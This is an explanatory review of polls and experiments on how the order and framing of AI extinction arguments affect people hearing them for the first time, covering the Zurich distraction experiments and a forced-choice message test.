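# How the order and framing of AI catastrophe arguments affect people who hear them for the first time

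## What counts as a first encounter, and how order and framing are measured

Some researchers and company heads in artificial intelligence (AI) argue that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. This is called the extinction argument or the existential-risk argument. Other critics of AI focus on present harms, which AI already causes or is about to cause, such as job loss, bias, deepfakes and harm to children. Someone new to the extinction argument may react differently if a talk opens with it than if the talk opens with lost jobs. The reaction may also depend on who the speaker is and what comparisons they use. Researchers and pollsters have measured such differences with experiments, message tests and surveys. Their results are relevant to how someone who believes the argument can present it to a newcomer both persuasively and honestly.

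A first encounter is the first time a person hears or reads the extinction argument with its supporting reasons. Films about murderous robots and headlines do not count, because someone who has seen only those knows the conclusion but has never had to weigh the premises.

### Why a clean first encounter is now rare

Few American adults are new to the subject of AI. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 of them how much they had heard, read or seen about it. About 78% reported a moderate amount or more, and 4% reported none.

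That question concerned AI in general, but a Politico poll published on 16 September 2026 asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September. Of these, 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate, or 63% together (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). A further 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). The options gave no probabilities, so a person who puts the risk at one in twenty and a person who puts it at one in three could both have chosen "moderate".

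Many respondents had probably heard the conclusion that AI could kill everyone in the week of the poll. Shortly before it, a researcher had quit Anthropic, a leading AI developer, claiming that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then called on American AI companies to slow down together, and Landymore notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call. Many respondents also had a view of the people giving these warnings, with about half thinking AI leaders were sincere and 26% considering the warnings marketing.

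YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Newcomers who follow politics may now know that liberals are more worried before they hear the reasons for that worry.

None of these polls recorded whether people had ever heard the arguments for AI catastrophe, so the share of adults who could still have a first encounter in the strict sense is unknown and may be large. The share who could have a clean first encounter, with no prior opinion of the conclusion, looks small. The polls may understate that share, because there are signs that people give pollsters answers on matters they have never considered.

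A much-quoted figure, repeated by the technology site Android Central, is that 53% of Americans think AI will probably destroy humanity. It comes from a YouGov poll for Yahoo of 1,770 US adults, conducted between 23 and 27 October 2025. Respondents rated how likely five predictions were to "come true at some point in the future", including "AI will destroy humanity" (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). Twenty per cent thought this very likely and 34% somewhat likely, which comes to 53% after rounding; the other 47% thought it unlikely. There was no "not sure" option. The item came after 22 other questions about AI (13 for people who had never used a chatbot), some of them about romance with chatbots.

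In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample must have called both predictions likely. The two are hard to reconcile, though not strictly contradictory, and people with settled opinions would seldom endorse both.

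### Likelihood questions and ranking questions

Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023 and asked them to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. About 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. Climate change, asteroid impact and pandemics (8%) were also chosen more often than AI.

The same Rethink respondents also answered a likelihood question, and 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. One sample therefore produced both 4% and 22% in one sitting, depending on the question. Public concern may well have grown since then, but the difference between this 4% and the 53% of 2025 is not evidence that it did.

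If a person gives nuclear war a 30% chance of ending humanity and AI a 20% chance, her answer to a ranking question counts only for nuclear war, but on a likelihood question she can say yes to both. Shares in a ranking must therefore add up to 100%, while likelihood shares don't have to. When YouGov had Americans rate nine possible causes of extinction in April 2023, 70% thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 67% said so of world war, 62% of an act of God and 44% of AI, which add up to 243% for those four causes alone.

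A ranking measures how AI compares with the other items on the list, so a longer list can lower AI's share even if no one's opinion of AI has improved. Answers also depend on the time limit. "At some point in the future" includes the next million years, and Rethink's figure more than doubled when the limit moved from ten years to fifty.

### Order effects

An order effect is a difference in people's final judgement caused only by the sequence in which they meet the same material. It can arise from whether a speaker discusses present harms or extinction first, whether a rebuttal comes before or after the argument it answers, or which question a pollster asks first.

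To isolate the effect of order, researchers must have every participant read both the argument and the rebuttal, and vary only which comes first. If half the participants read the argument alone and the other half also read a rebuttal, any difference between the groups reflects the rebuttal's content. Similarly, comparing a talk on present harms, such as job loss, with a talk on extinction measures the effect of the subject, so a test of order requires everyone to hear both talks.

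YouGov informally tested the effect of question order in April 2023. It had already polled 20,810 adults, asking first whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then whether they supported a pause in AI development (in a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity"), and then how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Critics objected that the earlier questions had primed people. In a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question to the end and placed AI among eight other threats. In the first poll, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, compared with 18% and 28% in the second. The similar results are reassuring but not conclusive, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects could have cancelled out.

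Naming a threat seems to be enough to raise concern about it. In the second poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending before any cause was named. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, even though the first question already covered every cause. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more probable than the general event that contains it.

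Pollsters cannot eliminate order effects, so they try to spread them evenly across respondents. For AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 US adults, the pollsters shuffled the items in a list and gave half the sample the answer options in reverse order. The method note to an April 2026 Fox News poll on AI simply warns readers that "question wording and order can influence results".

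### The benchmark of an ideal reasoner

To call an order effect a mistake, one needs a standard of correct reasoning. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply in odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. For example, a listener might start out believing that an AI catastrophe is 5% likely, hear an argument that triples the odds, and hear a counterargument that halves them.

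| | Argument first | Counterargument first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 19 (5%) | 1 to 19 (5%) |
| After the first message | 3 to 19 (13.6%) | 0.5 to 19 (2.6%) |
| After both messages | 1.5 to 19 (7.3%) | 1.5 to 19 (7.3%) |

Multiplication gives the same product in either order, so the listener ends at about 7.3% both ways. A rebuttal counts for less when it comes first, because the listener has not yet heard what it rebuts, but the argument then also counts for less when it follows. The final probability is the same because having heard A and then B is the same evidence as having heard B and then A.

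A final belief that depends on order departs from this standard. If people who heard the argument first finished at 10%, and people who heard it last finished at 6%, the order effect would be four percentage points. Psychologists would call this a primacy effect, because the earlier message kept too much weight. The opposite pattern is a recency effect. At least one of the two groups would have misjudged the evidence, though the gap alone would not be enough to tell which. Both groups could also misjudge it without any gap, for example if both finished at 40% when the evidence did not support that figure.

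The middle row of the table matters in practice because some people stop halfway. Their estimate is then 13.6% or 2.6%, depending on which half they heard, and either figure is a correct response to that half. Much of the effect of order outside the laboratory may come from these people.

### Framing effects

A framing effect is a difference in judgement caused by the wording, emphasis or comparison used to present an issue. Equivalence framing states the same fact in different words, such as "a 5% chance that AI destroys humanity" and "a 95% chance that it does not". An ideal reasoner would respond to both in the same way. Emphasis framing highlights different facts, as when one article focuses on lost jobs and another on lost control. An ideal reasoner may respond differently to the two articles because they give different information. An emphasis effect therefore does not prove that the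 audience is irrational or the speaker deceptive, though the selection of facts may still be misleading.

Nearly all framing in the AI debate is emphasis framing, including the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war in the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. YouGov tested a modest case in its second poll, randomly assigning respondents one of three questions about a six-month pause. Support was 57% and opposition 22% with the bare question, 61% and 19% when the question cited more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears, and 60% and 20% when it also included the critics' reply. With roughly 330 people per version, a gap of less than about seven points could easily be chance, so the test rules out a large effect but not a small one. The version citing only the leaders repeated the first poll's question word for word, but support in that poll was 69%. This eight-point difference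 between two polls in one month was larger than any difference between the three versions.

Rethink Priorities found a much larger gap between its own poll and one by Monmouth University. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of its respondents expected more good than harm from AI, compared with 48% in Rethink's poll. Rethink suspects that Monmouth's phrase made people picture hostile machines, but Rethink's question also offered more gradations of answer, and answer format can shift results by itself.

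### Study designs

A between-subjects experiment assigns people at random to different messages and compares the groups. Random assignment spreads age, politics and earlier exposure to AI news about evenly across the groups, so a large enough difference between them can be attributed to the messages. But if most participants have already heard the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, the experiment measures how the messages affect people familiar with that claim, rather than people hearing it for the first time.

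In a before-and-after design, the same people answer the same questions before and after a message. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers polled the audience of a Harvard University event and matched the answers of 89 people. The design shows whose answers changed and by how much, which a comparison of groups cannot. But it often lacks a comparison group, so researchers can't tell how much the answers would have changed without the message, for instance because the first questionnaire made people think about the topic. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are also not typical of the general public.

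In preregistration, researchers file their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before they see any data. A study with many messages and many outcomes will produce some striking difference by chance, and preregistration stops researchers from presenting that difference as the one they predicted.

A demand effect is a change in answers caused by respondents guessing what the researchers hope to find. Before-and-after designs are prone to this because anyone asked the same question before and after a speech can work out the purpose. Wording can also cause it, so Rethink Priorities rewrote YouGov's pause question, changing the thousand technology leaders it mentioned to "some" and adding a dissenting view. It found 51% in support. It also asked people to estimate how many other Americans thought extinction by AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people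 attribute to others a view they are embarrassed to hold. The median guess was 13%, while 9% said they held this view themselves. Embarrassment or misjudgement of other people could explain the gap, and Rethink Priorities could not separate the two.

### Belief, worry, policy support and willingness to act

A message can affect one outcome without affecting another, and reports of "concern about AI" often combine belief and worry. Belief is what a person thinks will happen, sometimes recorded as a p(doom), a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Worry is how much the prospect troubles the person. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a question beginning "how concerned are you" mixes the two, because respondents may report how probable they find the outcome, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Rethink therefore asked about worry in daily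 life, and 72% worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Three years of news came between the two surveys, but they also measured different things, since a person can agree that a risk is concerning when a pollster raises it without worrying about it in daily life.

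Support for AI policy can be much more common than belief in the catastrophe arguments. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Much of that support may not come from fear of extinction by a runaway system, since 52% of the same respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Support can even be higher in a group that is more sceptical. In Rethink's 2023 poll, women were more doubtful than men that AI would surpass human intelligence, but more favourable to a pause.

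Willingness to act means being willing to give money, write to a representative or change a vote. Opinion polls rarely measure this, and their closest substitute is a question about which issues matter most. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI among their two top issues.

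## Extinction headlines or present-harm headlines: the Zurich experiments

Some critics believe that the extinction argument draws attention away from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom.

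### Who thinks extinction talk is a distraction, and why

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find two main complaints in it. The first is that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations to build AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that a narrow group of executives and technologists comes to dominate the debate about risk.

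In February 2024, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples of real harm include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, housing discrimination, and wage theft by management software. They accuse corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and they warn the public and regulators not to be fooled. In January 2026, Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* reported that Bender was still more concerned about immediate risks than about any threat to humanity.

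The hypothesis also has supporters inside the industry. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, as a supporter alongside Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that politicians also benefit, because talk of future catastrophe hides their failure to deal with present problems.

Huw Price, another philosopher, objected to the Nature editorial. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and he asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. But even if both risks deserve attention, talking about one could still reduce concern about the other.

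Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and found little. Investment in AI did grow alongside such talk, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They also doubt that attention is zero-sum, since worry about one danger of a technology can make people look for others. They are not neutral, since one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their evidence comes mostly from laws, funding and corporate behaviour rather than measurements of what people think after reading about extinction.

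### Five headlines of one kind

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants for three studies through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part in more than one study. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

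In all three between-subjects experiments, one group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short lead text. Another group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the sets would differ in subject but not in style or political slant. As a result, the experiments did not test the more sensational coverage that some critics have in mind.

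Participants then rated possible effects of AI. In Study 1 they rated capability, or how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. The researchers then decided that this wording mixed several judgements, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant the outcome would be if it occurred). In Study 3 they asked about capability, likelihood and impact, and each participant rated every statement. In the earlier studies, each participant had rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

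### What the extinction headlines changed

Participants in Study 3 thought AI less capable of causing existential harm than present harm, and they also thought existential harm less likely. Present harms remained the greater concern even among people who had just read about extinction. (Extinction also came last among the themes that Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, put through a message test.)

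It is harder to explain why participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, since the question told them to assume that the outcome had occurred. The scale may be part of the reason, because someone who gives mass job losses a 9 out of 10 has only one point left for anything worse. But Price's argument depends on people seeing that extinction would be far worse than other harms, and these ratings show no sign that participants did.

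The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on each rating, with p-values before and after a correction for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
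| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
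| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The headlines did make AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point while the others stayed put. The effect in Study 3 was about as large on the five-point scale. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about 3% of the range instead of 6%, and it was not statistically significant after the correction. The capability question is also a lenient test of persuasion, because a reader can accept that AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting one.

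Six of the seven effects on immediate risks are positive, but they should be negative if extinction talk distracted people from present harms. The only effect with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 is a rise of 0.18 in Study 1. Perhaps reading about extinction made some participants think worse of AI in general.

### Why 69 hypotheses need a correction

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect, so when there is no effect, about one test in 20 will still lead them to report one.

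Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, with 18 for the first study, 27 for the second and 24 for the third. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would be expected to give p-values below 0.05. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or about 97%. An adjustment allows for this by raising each p-value. The simplest method multiplies it by the number of tests, and other methods raise it less.

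The correction matters most for the one result that favours the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the conventional 0.05 threshold, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss the result, since 0.049 would have been almost the same evidence.

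Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt. It had more participants, each of whom rated more statements, and impact ratings rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. That figure and its unadjusted p-value imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) of about −0.2 to +0.4. Study 3 could therefore have missed a small distraction effect, but one as large as the drop in Study 2 is unlikely, at least among Americans. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so Study 3 could not have detected a drop that occurred only in Britain.

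Some readers overstated the results. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls them "rather definitive" and adds that information about existential risk seems clearly to increase concern about immediate risks. After adjustment, only Study 1 supports the second claim. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says only that talk of distant dangers does "not automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

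Ratings are also an indirect test of this hypothesis, which is about how people divide their attention, because a participant can rate every risk highly. Asking participants to rank the risks, or to choose which problem to spend money on, would test it more directly. Hoes and Gilardi included rankings and a petition in the earlier studies but dropped them from Study 3, and they base their conclusion on the ratings.

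### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

The Zurich results are evidence against the hypothesis that extinction headlines distract individual readers from present harms. Institutions may behave differently, because an editor has only one front page and a parliament has limited time for debate. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept that Hoes and Gilardi's finding weighs against a simple individual-level version of the hypothesis, but think it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

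Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* makes a policy version of the argument. It recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks because resources are limited. It also welcomes the move away from existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris. This advice could be right even if extinction headlines don't distract newspaper readers from present harms.

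Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from 16,312 articles, and sorted the impacts into six categories. Societal risks made up 50.6% of the coverage and existential risks 7.24%, ahead of only environmental risks. These proportions make it hard to argue that extinction had pushed everything else out of the news, but they don't show how much coverage present harms would have received without it. The sample is also missing about three-quarters of the articles the researchers wanted, because of paywalls and missing pages.

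The evidence on legislation is more anecdotal. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement, even though it followed a surge of interest in extinction risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, people worried about biased systems may want to spend money on cleaning training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction.

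The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once believed the distraction argument and has publicly said he was wrong. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him distinguishing distraction of individuals from distraction of "advocacy coalitions that influence public policy", and he thinks neither has happened. In his view, campaigners on extinction and on present harms have often benefited from each other's work since the Biden order, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. The post suggests that any damage was probably to AI safety, because officials hostile to AI ethics also became hostile to the word "safety". Neither view is based on a comparison with what would have happened if one group had kept quiet.

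### Framing, order and the reverse effect

No group in the Zurich experiments read both kinds of headline, so the experiments tested emphasis framing, not order. To test order, researchers could have every participant read the same ten headlines, with half the participants starting with the five on extinction and half with the five on present harms. The Zurich results don't show which subject a speaker should put first in a talk that covers both.

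Such a speaker would also want to know whether hearing about present harms distracts people from extinction risk. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that this is a separate question and that there is no strong reason to expect the same answer. The Zurich design included the groups needed to examine it, but Hoes and Gilardi's article evaluates only the original hypothesis.

Reading five headlines with lead texts also differs greatly from hearing the extinction argument for the first time. Readers see the claim that AI might be catastrophic but few of the reasons for it, and many participants had probably seen similar headlines during 2023. A talk or long article that sets out the premises could affect beliefs more, or provoke objections that a headline does not.

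Participants gave their ratings in the same survey in which they read the headlines, so the experiments cannot show how long any change lasted. The critics worry mainly about months of repeated coverage, which may affect people differently from a few minutes of reading. The fieldwork also took place in the first half of 2024, more than two years before the resignation at Anthropic and the polls of September 2026. Five headlines about extinction would probably be less novel to a participant recruited today.

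## Jobs, children or extinction: a forced-choice test of 18 messages

Participants in the Zurich experiments could rate every risk highly. Trippenbach and colleagues instead made people choose between short messages about different AI risks. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst.

The four authors work for organisations that try to influence public opinion and policy. One is at the agency Blue State, one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and two are at the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to pay more attention to AI. They take the extinction argument seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But they doubt such warnings can move most other people, so they recommend campaigning on everyday harms.

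### The five-country survey behind the test

In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, while 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Yet respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as part of the wider pressures that make their lives less secure.

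Accounts of the survey disagree about loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it, along with a British government survey, as evidence that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%. A LessWrong post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, says Seismic found that such concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The figures may come from differently worded questions, but they can't both describe the trend in the same opinion.

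Seismic also looked for people who might take political action. Respondents placed themselves between two opposed statements on each of 15 scales, and an algorithm sorted them into 20 groups with similar answers. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presents five of these groups as the closest to civic action. The researchers chose the five partly because their members were more inclined to act, so the survey doesn't show that concern about AI made them active. One of the five, which Seismic calls World Guardians and puts at 31.2 million people, is affluent, socially progressive and worried about climate change and AI in warfare. Trippenbach and colleagues think this group also considers existential risk from AI, which suggests that the extinction argument may have a larger receptive audience than the public average implies.

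The authors also cite Google searches as evidence that extinction talk has not engaged the public. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the one-sentence extinction statement came out, but stayed rare. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The authors acknowledge that search data are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting political activity.

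### How the test worked

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online, using quotas and weights to make the sample resemble the population. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. One mental health message read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

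The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw four messages drawn at random from the 18 and picked the most and least compelling, then did the same with another random four, for 15 questions in all. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

The simplest way to score a message is:

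score = (times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown

Scores range from −1, for a message that everyone picks as worst whenever it appears, to +1, for one that everyone picks as best. The 1,063 participants each answered 15 questions with four messages per question, so each of the 18 messages was shown about 3,540 times, or three to four times per person on average. With that many showings, chance would rarely move a message's score by more than about 0.05.

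For an invented example, suppose that 100 people each see the same four messages once.

| Message | Picked best | Picked worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

The scores add up to zero because everyone who picks a best message must also pick a worst one. A message with a score of zero is therefore average for the set, and one with a negative score is below average. The scores don't measure whether a message persuades anyone.

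Some people give high marks to everything when they rate messages. MaxDiff avoids this problem by making people choose, which reveals small preferences.

### What people chose

Messages about jobs had the highest average score of the six themes. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. Respondents were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average.

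Mental health and existential risk each had only three messages, so one message could noticeably change a theme's average. The line about the AI therapist did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health, and without it the other two messages averaged zero. A better-written message might have raised the average for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme mattered more than the style, since messages about jobs and children did better than the rest however they were framed. Within those two themes, messages that stated a risk did better than messages that appealed to consensus or told a story. But the researchers acknowledge that they tested few of the messages a campaigner could write.

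Some groups differed from the national pattern:

- People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs.
- Women were more receptive than men to messages about children, which were also the second choice of people without children.
- Inequality messages did best among people aged 25 to 34, and mental health messages among those aged 35 to 44.
- Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

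In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk "the lowest-performing theme across all demographics", and they repeat this in a summary on the Centre for Future Generations' website. Their detailed results don't support it. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. A sample of this size would normally include only about 125 people of that age, so the ranking for that group is uncertain, but the claim about all demographics is still wrong. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post proposing a new communications body for AI safety, repeats the claim.

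Jobs came first in the test, but a jobs message could still produce few letters to Congress. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

### Three explanations for extinction coming last

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The message test didn't examine any of these mechanisms, and the authors acknowledge having no direct evidence that they operate in communication about AI.

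The argument about death relies on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. Everyone then judges someone who has criticised their country, and the theory predicts that those who wrote about death will be harsher.

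Many early studies found this effect, but when Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a 1994 experiment at many sites, in a project called Many Labs 4, they found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory replied that the project had departed from its own plan for sample sizes. When they analysed the data according to that plan, they found an effect at the sites that used the original researchers' advice. The effect is still disputed, and even if it is real, being harsher on a critic of one's country is very different from dismissing a warning about AI.

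The message test gives another reason to doubt that thoughts of death are enough to make people reject a message. If they were, the messages about weapons of mass destruction and children should also have done badly. Weapons of mass destruction are a reminder of death, and focus groups discussing children kept returning to Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. The paper also counts *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the works that successfully mobilised the public. It attributes the film's success to the audience's memories of the Second World War and images of Hiroshima, but such memories would hardly have made the film less of a reminder of death.

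Exponential growth bias has much firmer support. A quantity that doubles every year is about 1,000 times larger after ten years, and most people guess far too low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1975, including recent work that found the bias in highly educated people who knew about it. The bias could well make people sceptical of a scenario in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. It is less clear why it would weaken a short message, which doesn't have to involve estimating any growth.

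The paper's third explanation draws on the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they have related it to themselves. Many experiments have found this effect, but it concerns memory and doesn't establish that people ignore dangers with no parallel in their own lives. Evidence on that claim from related fields is mixed. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Emphasising social relevance did most to make people share articles and petitions. Getting people to think about the future worked best for a broad range of actions, including donating and volunteering, so distant dangers may still motivate people.

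A hypothetical danger may also raise concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which stories about identifiable victims raised concern about AI. The most compelling story was a hypothetical one about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, while the others came from news reports. This suggests that an extinction message could do better if it featured a specific person. The LessWrong post makes the related point that a story in which everyone dies leaves the audience with nobody to rescue and no part to play.

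Another, simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* covers five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should devote far more resources to preventing human extinction, but the median American put the probability of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. Someone with these views could care about preventing extinction and still find job losses a better reason to write to a politician this week.

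### How much a ranking can show

Extinction would score −0.40 in the invented example whether all 100 people would sign a petition after reading any one of the four messages or none of them would. To find out whether an extinction message persuades people, researchers would have to compare people who read it with people who read nothing.

An average can also obscure which people a campaign most needs, because MaxDiff records which message people prefer but not how strongly they feel about it. In the example, ten people found extinction the most compelling message and 40 preferred the jobs message. If the ten would give up their weekends for the cause and the 40 would do nothing, extinction would be the better message for recruiting volunteers.

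The test is also a poor model of how people first encounter the extinction argument. A single sentence is too short to include the argument's premises, and by the last question a typical respondent had seen extinction messages about ten times, always next to three alternatives. The result is more useful for choosing a slogan than for planning a half-hour explanation of why AI might be dangerous.

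The authors' advice also depends on a political prediction. They hope that pressure over jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would then help to prevent catastrophes too. They accept that it might lead only to narrow measures, such as age limits on chatbots, that do nothing about extinction. (Whether someone whose main fear is extinction can honestly campaign on jobs is a separate question.)

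### From choosing a message to acting on it

People who say a message would make them sign a petition often don't sign one. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They offered each person a choice of an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition on AI, automation and work. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% signed on the petition website.

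The most popular petition also changed between choosing and signing. In the control group, whose members had not read a political statement about AI, 17% chose the pessimistic petition and 16% the balanced one. Among everyone who signed a petition, 52% signed the balanced one and 36% the pessimistic one. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different people, but it suggests that the message people prefer in a survey may not produce the most action.

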